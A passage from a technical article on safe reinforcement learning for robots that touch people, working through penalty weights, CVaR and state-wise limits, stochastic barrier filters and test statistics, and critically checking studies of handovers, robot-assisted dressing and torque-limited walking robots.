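so it chooses $s = 1/(2\lambda)$ and violates the limit with probability $1/(4\lambda^2)$. With a weight of 10, this is 0.25%. With a weight of 100, it is 0.0025%. No finite weight brings it to zero, because the first small increase in speed adds almost no risk and is always worth its price.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that under certain conditions a finite penalty does enforce a hard constraint. The robot must never enter a set of failure states, and entering one ends the episode and incurs a penalty $p$. They show that when $p$ exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state, meaning any state from which failure can still be avoided. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further changes neither result.

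The proof requires failure to be certain and reasonably quick once the robot has left the viable states. If failure always comes within $T_f$ steps, leaving incurs a discounted penalty of at least $\gamma^{T_f} p$, while the reward the robot can collect before then is bounded. A large enough penalty therefore always makes leaving a bad choice. In the previous example, a slightly faster handover was only slightly more likely to fail, so there was no such jump in the expected penalty.

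If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, their formula shows that a penalty above

$$\gamma^{-T_f}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right]$$

is sufficient. Take an arm that moves at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and must not touch a trapped hand. Once it can no longer stop in time, it reaches the hand within 0.16 s, or 16 steps at 100 steps per second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of about 20 is enough. If failure could take three seconds, the formula would require about 2,000. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two connected unsafe states. For the arm, that means a penalty for approaching too fast to stop instead of one for the impact.

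This result is stronger than a zero duality gap, but a robot near people meets few of its conditions. The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, and people's movements are not deterministic. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if the robot has states from which it can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If it has no such states, they expect the penalty to make the policy perform worse on its task.

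The policy also has to be exactly optimal. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so lowering its value estimate for an unsafe state can change the estimate for a safe one nearby. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether a finite penalty would still ensure safety. However, they cite a benchmark on Safety Gym in which penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimization, so penalties may work well even without a proof.

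The theorem covers only a budget of zero. With any other budget, the right penalty can leave safe and unsafe policies tied, as the weight of 10 did for slow and fast handovers. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar tie and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

The theorem also fails for a popular learning method, even with an exact optimum. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind SAC-Lag, rewards a policy for its entropy, the randomness of its choices. The optimal policy then picks action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\theta}$, where $q$ is the action's long-term value and the temperature $\theta$ sets the weight of the entropy. This probability is never zero. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty makes such a policy entirely safe, although a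 large enough penalty makes the chance of an unsafe action as small as desired.

Suppose a robot has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worth 10 less. At a temperature of 1, the robot picks the unsafe action with probability of about 0.0000454. At 100 steps per second, it does so about once for every four minutes it spends in such states. At a temperature of 2, it does so more than once every two seconds.

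The solution is to run the policy's most likely action, as engineers often do after training, instead of sampling one at random. This makes the policy safe again once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, still assuming deterministic dynamics and an exact optimum. Entropy can also make policies more robust to noise. In simulation, the team trained a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without noise, then added noise to their actions and ran 100 episodes per setting. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise because they stayed farther from failure. They also did less of their task, with the pendulum leaning less towards its target angle and some hoppers standing still.

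### Limits on the worst episodes

A designer who accepts some risk can constrain the bad episodes instead of the average one. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst share $\beta$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[X - z\big]_+ \right\}.$$

The best $z$ is the threshold that separates the worst episodes from the rest. Over the worst 1% of handovers, the mild policy has a CVaR of 2 N. In the severe policy's worst 1%, half the handovers stay within the force limit and half exceed it by 200 N, so its CVaR is 100 N. A CVaR limit of 10 N would accept the mild policy and reject the severe one.

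CVaR is still an average, though over fewer episodes. A policy that exceeds the force limit by 1,000 N in one handover out of 10,000 has a CVaR of 10 N at the 1% level. Estimating CVaR also takes a lot of data, because only ten of every 1,000 handovers fall in the worst 1%. A sample of that size has a 90% chance of missing the 1,000 N event, and the policy would then appear never to exceed the limit.

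State augmentation, the idea behind an algorithm called Sauté RL, aims to keep every episode within budget. It gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input, which starts at $z_0 = d$ and shrinks with every cost:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

Once the remaining budget $z$ turns negative, a large penalty replaces the reward. A robot that has used up its budget on one hard contact can therefore learn to be gentle for the rest of the handover. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a similar-looking augmentation, but theirs gives the policy the multiplier as an input and controls only a long-run average.

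A policy that keeps the total excess below 2 N in every episode also keeps the force below 142 N, because the excess in any one step cannot be larger than the total. The table below applies each kind of limit to the two policies, assuming that every violation lasts one step.

| Limit | Mild policy | Severe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess of at most 1 N | Meets it | Meets it |
| Violations in at most 1% of episodes | Breaks it (50%) | Meets it (0.5%) |
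| Mean excess of at most 10 N in the worst 1% | Meets it (2 N) | Breaks it (100 N) |
| Total excess of at most 2 N in every episode | Meets it | Breaks it |

The last limit treats an exceeded budget as a failure state, so the theorem on safe value functions applies if its conditions hold. If they don't, the extra input doesn't provide a guarantee. A robot with 2 N left in its budget can't predict that an unexpected hand movement will use 200 N, and the budget is no use after the impact.

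### A limit for every starting state

An expectation also averages over the situations in which episodes begin. Suppose one person in 100 rests a hand on the table, and the robot always exceeds the force limit with that person and never with anyone else. The expected number of violations is 0.01 per handover, which may be within budget, but that person is exposed to excessive force every time.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, argue that expectation-based constraints have a fatal flaw because they combine episodes from all starting states. They instead require the expected cost to stay within budget from each starting state from which some policy can achieve this. They add that tail-risk constraints have the same flaw.

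Ma and colleagues replace the single Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. The multiplier should go to zero where the limit is easy to meet and settle at a positive value where the limit restricts the policy. It grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit, so a very large multiplier indicates that a state is infeasible, such as when a vehicle is too close to an obstacle to brake in time. In practice, they choose a threshold above which they treat the multiplier as infinite.

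They also claim that the best reward under state-wise limits is at least as high as under the average limit. This seems to be a mistake. If every starting state can be made safe, a policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average, as another of their theorems states. The average limit therefore allows more policies, and its best reward cannot be lower. Their algorithm did earn higher rewards than earlier methods in experiments, but that would reflect better training rather than an advantage of the stricter limit.

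The new limit still applies to expected cost, so a person in a given situation can still receive a rare, severe blow. The equal-mean example applies to each state as it did to the whole. The network also has to estimate costs for states that were rare or absent in training.

The definition of a state also matters. If the robot's camera cannot detect whether a hand is resting on the table, the policy receives the same input for a free hand and a resting one. Its estimate of the expected cost then averages over both cases, which again obscures the cost to the person whose hand is resting on the table.

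### What a clean test record proves

When a method gives no usable bound, or nobody knows whether its assumptions hold, testing has to provide the evidence. The $3/n$ rule of thumb for clean records follows from a short calculation. Suppose a robot violates the limit with probability $p$ per handover. The chance of $n$ independent handovers without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a record 5% of the time satisfies

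$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If one violation occurs in the $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

A short test can miss the severe policy's violations. The policy has a 61% chance of completing 100 test handovers without a violation, in which case its measured mean excess is zero. The chance of a clean record falls to 5% only after about 600 handovers. Supporting a claim of at most one violation in 10,000 handovers takes 30,000 handovers without a violation, which is more than 60 eight-hour days at one handover per minute.

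These numbers assume independent trials, which tests with people rarely provide. If 30 people each do 100 handovers and violations depend on how a person holds their hand, the 3,000 trials are not independent. Even with no violations, the share of people for whom the robot regularly fails could then be as high as about 10%, because the relevant $n$ is 30. Retraining the policy also restarts the count, since the old trials tested a different policy.

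A record without violations should be interpreted the same way even when a proof supports the method. Thumm and colleagues took 100 clamping measurements and found no violations. If these were random samples, they would bound the violation rate only at about 3%. But the researchers chose the body parts and tools themselves, so the measurements are better evidence of whether the energy model is right than of how often a person would be hurt.

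### Barriers that hold on average

Barrier filters lose their hard guarantee when the disturbance has no upper bound. Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which gives even enormous disturbances a small positive probability. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded disturbances will eventually leave any bounded safe set, with probability one. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes that guarantees for all time can be impossible in this case, and analyses a finite number of steps.

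"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If a disturbance must be ten standard deviations from its mean to break the limit, a robot taking 100 steps per second would run, on average, for longer than the age of the universe before breaking it. If three standard deviations are enough, the robot would break the limit about every seven seconds. The size of the margin, and whether the noise follows a bell curve that far out, therefore matter more than the theoretical result.

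Cosner and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold on average at each step. For a robot that updates its command at intervals, the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \ge \rho\, h(x_k),$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the robot must expect to keep. (They write $\alpha$ for this share.) If $h$ can never exceed $M$, the chance of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

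$$1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\rho^K.$$

For the 0.5 J energy barrier, $M$ is 0.5 J, and an arm at rest starts with $h(x_0) = M$. With $\rho = 0.999$, the bound on the probability of a violation is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. At 100 steps per second, the bound is of little use for anything longer than a second or two.

A filter that computes energy from the expected speed also overestimates its margin, because the square of a noisy speed is on average larger than the square of its mean. If the speed of the 4 kg arm has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, its expected energy is 0.02 J higher than the energy computed from its expected speed. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction for this effect, which for the arm is exactly 0.02 J. They tested their method in simulation on systems including a four-legged robot walking along a narrow path.

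Further assumptions can give stronger bounds. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* assumes that the variance of $h$ at each step is limited and that $h$ never falls far below its expected value in one step. If the arm's energy margin has a standard deviation of 0.01 J per step and never falls more than 0.05 J below expectation, the paper's bound for 100 steps is 0.17%, compared with 9.5% from the simpler bound. Over 1,000 steps, however, the paper's bound is 85%, which is worse than the simpler one.

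*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) constrains the probability of meeting the barrier condition at each step, instead of constraining the mean. If that probability is at least $1-\delta$ at each step, then $H$ steps are all safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. This holds even if the steps are not independent, because the condition applies in every safe state the robot could reach. To guarantee a 99% chance that 1,000 steps are all safe, $\delta$ has to be about one in 100,000.

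The designer must then show that a command meets this condition, and the required margin depends on what is known about the noise. If only its mean and standard deviation are known, Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which requires a mean margin of at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations. For a contact force with a standard deviation of 1 N, the table shows how far below the limit the expected force must stay.

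| Known about the noise | Margin for a 1% risk per step | Margin for a 0.001% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 9.9 N | 316 N |
| It is Gaussian | 2.3 N | 4.3 N |
| It never exceeds 5 N | At most 5 N | At most 5 N |

A margin of 316 N exceeds the 140 N limit, so it rules out all contact. Assuming Gaussian disturbances reduces the margin to 4.3 N, but the stated risk is wrong if real disturbances have heavier tails. In the last row, a margin of 5 N restores the hard guarantee, as long as the bound is true.

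A designer who knows the noise only from recorded samples can still use the method, but the result then holds only with a certain confidence because the samples may be unrepresentative. By the $3/n$ rule, even showing that a single fixed command has a failure risk of at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples without a failure.

### Learned models, learned filters and cameras

The noise bounds assume that the designer has a model of the robot. If that model is learned from data, the guarantee also depends on the data. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer to a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1, and treats the robot's learned walking controller as a black box. It models the robot as a point that follows speed commands, and a network trained on about six minutes of walking predicts how the real motion differs from the command. A filter then corrects the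 speed command so that the barrier condition holds on average under the learned model.

SHIELD is a barrier filter with a probabilistic bound, and it prevents collisions but does not limit contact force. Unlike the shields for robot arms, it does not check a braking manoeuvre in advance. A plain penalty would carry a stronger guarantee under the conditions of the safe value function theorem, so the strength of a guarantee depends more on its assumptions than on the type of method.

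The bound comes from *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. Yang and colleagues base its assumptions on measurements, taking the variance from the recorded data and deriving the largest surprise per step from the length of the robot's stride. Six minutes of normal walking may include no shoves or slippery floors, so the real variance could be higher. The designer chooses a permitted risk for each short interval, and the risks of successive intervals add up. In their simulation, each interval lasted 0.1 s, so at a risk of 1% per interval, the bound would reach 100% after ten seconds.

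In 100 simulated runs of 2,000 steps each, the robot's share of unsafe steps stayed well below the permitted risk. But the permitted risk applies to intervals of ten steps, and an interval fails if even one of its steps is unsafe. The share of failed intervals could therefore be up to ten times the reported share of unsafe steps.

With an ordinary barrier filter, the real robot either hit an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on the filter's settings, while with SHIELD it passed without contact. The robot also walked among pedestrians outdoors, with an operator at a joystick. These tests suggest that the learned correction helps. The theory covers a single obstacle, and Yang and colleagues leave the proof for several obstacles to future work.

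The filter itself can also be learned. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, train a network that maps each state to a linear condition on the command, $a(x)^\top u \ge b(x)$. In one version, they start from a set of states known to be safe, try random commands in simulation or experiment, and label each command by whether the robot leaves the set shortly afterwards. The network learns to separate the two groups of commands, and a quadratic program applies the condition as in any barrier filter.

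The filter is valid only if every command it accepts is safe, but training only makes wrong classifications rare. Here too, an average can hide the problem. Suppose the network is right for 99% of commands in a test that samples states evenly, and 2% of those states lie near the edge of the safe set. If all its errors fall there, it is wrong about half the commands in the only states where the filter has to act. In the simulations, the learned filter closely matched one built from the true dynamics, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that every command it accepts is safe.

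Uncertain perception weakens every method that relies on knowing where the person is. Suppose a shield allows for a 3 cm error in the hand's measured position, and the true error along the direction of approach is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The hand is then closer than this margin allows in about 0.13% of measurements. No margin is enough if the camera misses the hand entirely, which can also happen.

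The proof is still useful in such cases, because the limit can break only when an assumption does:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(\text{some assumption fails}).$$

The designer can then test the assumption instead of the force. If the hand stays within the assumed margin throughout 10,000 recorded handovers, the chance that it leaves the margin in a future handover is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Each handover counts as one trial, even if the camera takes thousands of pictures during it, because a camera that loses sight of a hand usually loses it for many pictures in a row.

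## What happens when penalties and hard filters are tried on contact tasks?

Mulkana and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for handovers from an open palm, with a penalty on contact force. They then added an energy filter and tested the combination on 12 people. Hard contacts became rare in simulation, and every force they measured on a person was low. But the filter's energy cap is too high to guarantee the 50 N limit they set for the palm, so something other than the filter probably kept the forces low.

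### A price for every newton

The simulated UR3e arm earns 500 points when its gripper reaches the object. Until then, it loses points in proportion to its distance from the hand. Touching the hand adds a term that depends on the force $F$ and the limit $F_\tau = 50$ N. The paper gives one formula for forces up to the limit and another for forces above it, but both simplify to

$$r_s = F_\tau - F.$$

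Each extra newton therefore reduces the reward by the same amount above and below the limit. The term is a fixed-weight penalty on force, and the 50 N limit only sets where it changes from positive to negative.

In the final version this term has a weight of 2, so a contact earns $500 + 2(50 - F) = 600 - 2F$ points. A 10 N contact earns 580 points, but a 200 N contact still earns 200, and the total turns negative only above 300 N. The term can still favour gentle contact. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later loses about 6 points, and each extra newton loses 2, so the learner gains by slowing down whenever an extra step reduces the force by more than 3 N.

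Mulkana and colleagues compared several versions of the reward over 1,000 simulated episodes. The force exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes without the force term, 13% with the force term at a weight of 1, and 0.2% with the final version. The final version doubles the weight on force and adds two terms, one meant to discourage jerky motion and one that encourages large steps far from the hand and small steps close to it. Because the weight also changed, the two extra terms may not explain the whole improvement. Doubling the weight without them made the arm overly cautious.

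The team also trained policies with two established methods, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures, as explained below.

| Method | Success | Mean force | Standard deviation | Violations reported | Largest force, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 N | 14.7 N | 1 (0.20%) | 32 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 N | 29.6 N | 1 (0.20%) | 74 N |
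| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 N | 44.0 N | 7 (2.41%) | 324 N |

CPO has the lowest mean force and the most violations. Its large standard deviation shows that the low mean hides some very hard contacts. If no force is larger than $M$, then $F^2 \le MF$ in every episode, and averaging gives

$$M \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[F^2]}{\mathbb{E}[F]}.$$

If the paper's spreads are standard deviations over episodes, at least one CPO contact must have reached 324 N, above even the transient limit of 280 N. A policy that applies 324 N in 1.9% of episodes and no force in the rest would have the reported mean and spread.

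The violation counts and rates don't match. One violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1% and seven are 0.7%, but the reported rates would require about 500 and 290 episodes. The paper does not explain the difference. With one violation each, the data can't show whether ContactRL or SAC-Lagrangian is safer. ContactRL did complete far more handovers, but the team chose ContactRL's reward weights by comparing variants and reports no similar tuning for the other two methods.

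The simulated forces are probably more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what a person would feel. The simulated hand is a 0.5 kg flat plate, and the simulation apparently advances in steps of a sixtieth of a second. In the spring model, an impact on a free hand lasts less than half that time, so steps that long can't capture the peak force.

### Does 0.30 joules keep the force below 50 newtons?

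Mulkana and colleagues found that the trained policy, which chooses its actions partly at random, could not guarantee safety alone. They therefore smooth its commands and use a filter to scale down any speed at which the kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 J. They assume a moving mass of 0.93 kg, so the filter intervenes above 0.80 m/s.

They argue that this also keeps the force below 50 N, because force is the rate at which momentum changes. But an energy cap doesn't determine how quickly momentum changes. At 0.80 m/s, the assumed mass has a momentum of 0.75 N·s. Stopping the mass in a tenth of a second takes an average force of 7.5 N. A clamped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm would stop it in about 5.5 ms, with an average force of 135 N and a peak of about 212 N (from $F = \sqrt{2KT}$).

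Even a 0.6 kg hand that is free to move would receive about 133 N. To keep the force on a clamped hand below 50 N, the energy cap would have to be about 0.017 J, an eighteenth of the chosen value. The gripper could then touch the hand at no more than 0.19 m/s.

The mass is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.93 kg for the arm and gripper together, but the gripper alone weighs roughly that much. If part of the arm raises the reflected mass to 3 kg, the filter would still allow 0.80 m/s, the actual energy would be 0.97 J, and the peak force on a clamped hand would be about 381 N.

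The filter can guarantee that the commanded speed stays below 0.80 m/s. If the arm never moves faster than commanded and the assumed mass is correct, it also guarantees that the energy stays within the cap. The 0.30 J cap would keep the impact force below the transient limit of 280 N, but it doesn't support the paper's claim about 50 N, and it doesn't limit the force of a slow squeeze.

### What 360 gentle handovers show

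In the tests with people, the real arm took five kinds of object from participants' palms, with the palm in one of two positions. Each person repeated each combination three times, for 360 trials in total. The measured force stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. Cylinders and screws led to higher forces than cubes.

The wrist sensor may have missed part of the peak. It takes a reading every 4 ms, and it sits behind the gripper, whose mass absorbs some of the impact. For an arm with a reflected mass of 3 kg, including the gripper, these two effects could reduce the reading to about half the true peak. A reading of 10 N could then mean 20 N on the hand, still well below 50 N.

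These low forces suggest that the filter was inactive at contact. In the spring model, a 20 N impact on a free hand corresponds to a speed of about 0.1 m/s, while the filter intervenes only above 0.80 m/s. For contact at the filter's limit to produce so little force, the palm would have to be dozens of times softer than assumed. So the learned policy, or something else that slowed the arm, probably kept the forces low. Running the unfiltered policy on the real robot could have tested this, but Mulkana and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered policies only in simulation, and the comparison they present covers speed and energy but not force.

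Participants had been told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper pick up the object. In a separate accuracy test, only half of 30 reaches ended within 1 cm of the target. A 1 cm error matters when a hand is resting on a table, because an arm would need 750 N to reach a point 1 cm inside a clamped hand.

If the trials were independent, 360 trials without a violation would put the violation rate below about 0.8% by the $3/n$ rule. But the trials involved only 12 people, so the robot could still regularly exceed the limit for about 22% of people. The degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical analysis also fit eight participants instead of 12, which suggests that the analysis left some participants out.

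### A learned force filter for dressing

Dressing someone also requires contact, though most of the force reaches the body through cloth. Simulators predict such forces poorly, so Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, trained a motion policy and a force model separately. They trained the policy in simulation to pull a sleeve over an arm using only camera images. For the force model, they recorded 264 real dressing trials with 11 people and trained a neural network to predict the force one step ahead.

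At each step, the system samples many possible movements and discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 N. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest probability under the vision policy. If no movement passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted force. The filter applies a hard test to predicted force, but it has no verified fallback like the braking manoeuvre in SARA shield.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on ten new people in 240 trials, divided equally among their method and two versions of the vision policy without the filter. The average excess over 5.4 N was 0.089 N with the filter, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 N for the unfiltered versions. The robot also covered 81% of the arm with the filter, compared with 71% without it. Without the filter, the sleeve often got caught on the person, and avoiding high forces prevented this.

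An average excess of 0.089 N could come from an excess of 1 N in 8.9% of steps or 9.6 N in 0.9% of steps. An excess of 9.6 N means a total force of 15 N, above which the researchers stopped a trial.

In about 4% of steps, none of the sampled movements had a predicted force below the limit. Sun and colleagues suggest sampling more movements, but there may be no safe movement to find if the sleeve is already caught tightly. The network predicts force only one step ahead, so the robot can make a movement that is safe now but leads to a snag later. Prediction errors also cause violations. The average error on new people was only 0.048 N, but that was about eight times the error on the people in the training data. The team suggests leaving a margin below the limit to allow for these errors.

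They also compared the filter with trained penalties in simulation. To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, they trained the vision policy in one simulator and tested it in another with different physical settings. The forces are in simulator units, not newtons.

| Method | Average excess force | Share of arm dressed | Training runs in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy alone | 45.45 | 77% | 0 |
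| Fixed penalty on high force | 7.51 | 58% | 7,987 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 4.83 | 52% | 8,278 |
| Vision policy with learned force filter | 2.65 | 74% | 225 |

Both penalties reduced the force considerably, but the robot dressed less of the arm. The filter reduced the force further and dressed nearly as much of the arm as the vision policy. It needed only a small fraction of the new data that the penalties did, because learning to predict a force is easier than relearning the whole task. Needing less data would matter even more with real people, who can't be asked to take part in 8,000 training runs.

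*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) argues that filtering out high-force movements does not always help the task. It instead fine-tunes the vision policy on real force measurements to handle people moving their arms during dressing. Participants in the 2023 trials were asked to hold still, so those trials don't show how well the filter would work with such movements.

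### Variable stiffness and energy budgets

A robot can also learn how softly to press. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained a Panda arm to push a peg through a maze by touch alone. The task involves no people, but the robot can't avoid contact because it has to feel its way along the walls and push aside loose obstacles. At each step, the policy chooses a movement of up to 3 cm in each direction and a virtual stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m.

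A second network, called a safety critic, estimates the risk that an action will lead to excessive force. If the estimate is above 0.7, a recovery policy replaces the action. The estimate multiplies the risk of a future violation by 0.65 for each step until it occurs, so even a certain violation a step away scores at most 0.65, and the recovery policy acts only when a violation is imminent.

The final policy completed 100 simulated runs without exceeding the force limit. A version with a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m had the fewest violations during training, but it was too soft to push through the obstacles. On the real robot, the learned policy succeeded in four of five trials, and in six of six after retraining with noisy sensor readings. A follow-up, *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025), runs the safety critic more often than the task policy so the robot can react faster.

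Some researchers limit energy because contact forces are hard to model. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) notes that brief force peaks, uncertain friction and abrupt changes at contact make precise force constraints difficult to write. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), the maze robot has an energy tank with a power limit, in addition to a 40 N force limit. The team could impose the energy limits as constraints during training, as a filter after training, or both.

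A policy trained only with the force limit consistently broke the power limit when run without the filter. With the filter, no policy broke either energy limit in simulation, but one trained with an energy budget of 8 J still exceeded the force limit twice. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that the method completed the task without any force violation.

Those two violations show why an energy filter needs a separate force limit. The filter let the controller use up to 6 J, which is enough for the maze and keeps the controller passive. But if all 6 J went into a clamped hand, the spring formula would give a peak force of about 950 N.

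The permitted actions also limit the force. A virtual spring of 1,000 N/m stretched by 3 cm pulls with 30 N, and a diagonal movement can raise this to 42 N. In slow contact, the robot can therefore barely exceed 40 N under any policy, so the absence of violations in this task is weaker evidence for the learned safety critic than it may seem.

Policies trained with an energy budget learned the task more slowly but used less energy. Only one tested policy had trained with both a budget and a power limit. It succeeded in only 62% of test runs on average, and its results varied greatly between training runs. On the real robot, the policies trained with energy limits completed all three of their trials, while the policy trained without them failed one of its three when it pressed too hard at a turn. Three trials are too few to say how much training with the limits helped.

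### Torque limits on walking robots

The clearest figures for learned torque limits come from walking robots. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose joints should not apply more than 3 N·m. Their method takes away part of the robot's future reward whenever it breaks a constraint. The share it loses is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right),$$

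where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excesses. The designer sets $p_i$, the largest share the robot can lose. With $p_i = 0.25$ and $c_i^{\max} = 1$ N·m, a torque of 3.4 N·m costs the robot 10% of its reward from that step onwards.

In simulation, at least one joint exceeded 3 N·m 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for N-P3O, a method that builds penalties into the learning algorithm. On the real robot, the rate also averaged 0.5% across stairs, a slope and a high platform, or about one control step every four seconds at 50 decisions per second. A variant that treated following the speed command as another constraint crossed 91% of obstacles, compared with 79%, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

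When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced every constraint strictly from the start of training, removing all future reward after any violation, the robot never learned to walk. An untrained robot breaks some constraint almost constantly, so it got no signal about which movements were better. Their working version strictly enforces constraints on falls, knee collisions and hard footsteps, but starts with mild penalties for torque and raises them during training.

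Other walking-robot studies use similar compromises:

- *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) adjusts the constraint limits during training to suit what the current policy can achieve.
- *PPO-EAL* (2026) constrains the joints of a larger robot to 75 N·m, although they become physically infeasible only at 80 N·m, and allows violations at a rate of 0.00005. The gap of 5 N·m leaves some room for error.
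- *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that the knee torque was above its limit for 0.006% of the time with learned constraints and 13.92% without them. The same policy broke a limit on joint deviation 6.45% of the time, so a good result on one constraint doesn't carry over to the others.

These figures show that training can make violations of a torque limit rare in familiar conditions, but not that it eliminates them. None of the figures is a limit on the force against a person.

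In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) added a filter to a policy trained with the *CaT* method. The filter passes the policy's torques through a quadratic program with limits on joint position, speed, torque and self-collision. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, it reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The filtered H1 had no violations in simulation, and the filter also eliminated them on a real Kinova arm.

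Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the model. As with a push against the energy barrier, the possible excess over the limit is the error divided by the barrier's gain. If the predicted joint acceleration is wrong by 2 rad/s² and the gain is 20 per second, the joint can exceed its speed limit by 0.1 rad/s. The filter estimates outside forces from the robot's motion, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. Contact with a person could cause the same problem because it also changes the forces abruptly.

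### Should the filter be on during training?

Muraccioli and colleagues add their filter after training, which lets them change the limits without retraining. A designer can also use the filter during training, so that the robot explores within the limits from the start. This is important if the robot trains on real hardware or near people.

In principle, a hard filter need not make the final policy worse. If it replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves the rest unchanged, the robot can still do anything that is safe, so the best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. Most real filters also block some safe commands, and the robot loses any reward those would have added. If 0.19 m/s is safe but the filter caps speed at 0.10 m/s, the last few centimetres of every handover take almost twice as long. The equal-reward result also applies only to the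 best possible policy, not to how quickly a learner finds it.

The policy may come to rely on the filter. With a cap of 0.19 m/s, commands of 0.19 and 1 m/s in the same direction produce the same motion and the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. If the policy has learned to command 1 m/s and someone later removes the filter, or it fails, the robot would reach the hand with 0.47 J of kinetic energy instead of 0.017 J, and the force on a clamped hand would be about 264 N.

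A simple remedy is to charge the policy for each correction:

$$r' = r - \kappa\,\|u_{\text{des}} - u^*\|^2,$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's command, $u^*$ is the filtered one, and $\kappa$ sets the price. A filter that leaves safe commands unchanged makes no correction to a safe policy, so this charge doesn't reduce that policy's reward. It does give the learner a reason to avoid commands that the filter would have to change.

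In the passivity study, Zhang and colleagues left the filter off during training for a related reason. They argue that a filter hides violations from the learner because it corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. The learner is then trained as if its own command had produced the result. The concern is plausible, but they did not train a comparison policy with their filter on.

Evidence from torque limits suggests the opposite. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) clips the simulated torques to what the motors can deliver, and the policy learns to issue fewer impossible commands than one trained without clipping. This is probably because the simulated robot otherwise benefits from torque that real motors can't supply, and clipping removes that benefit. The two results are compatible, since a filter removes both the harm and the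 benefit of an unsafe command. Whether the policy then avoids such commands depends on the rest of the reward.

Corrections can also make the motion jerky. A filter that replaces a 0.6 m/s command with hard braking changes the speed abruptly. Scaling the speed down to a fixed cap avoids this, because a command just above the cap needs only a tiny correction. Mulkana and colleagues smooth the policy's commands before applying the energy cap, an order that matters when the limit changes. If a distance-dependent limit fell from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s between two steps and their smoother came after the filter, it would mix the old command with the new one and send 0.36 m/s, which is above the new limit. Smoothing first keeps the command within the limit, but the filtered command can still change suddenly.

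### A multiplier in training and a projection at run time

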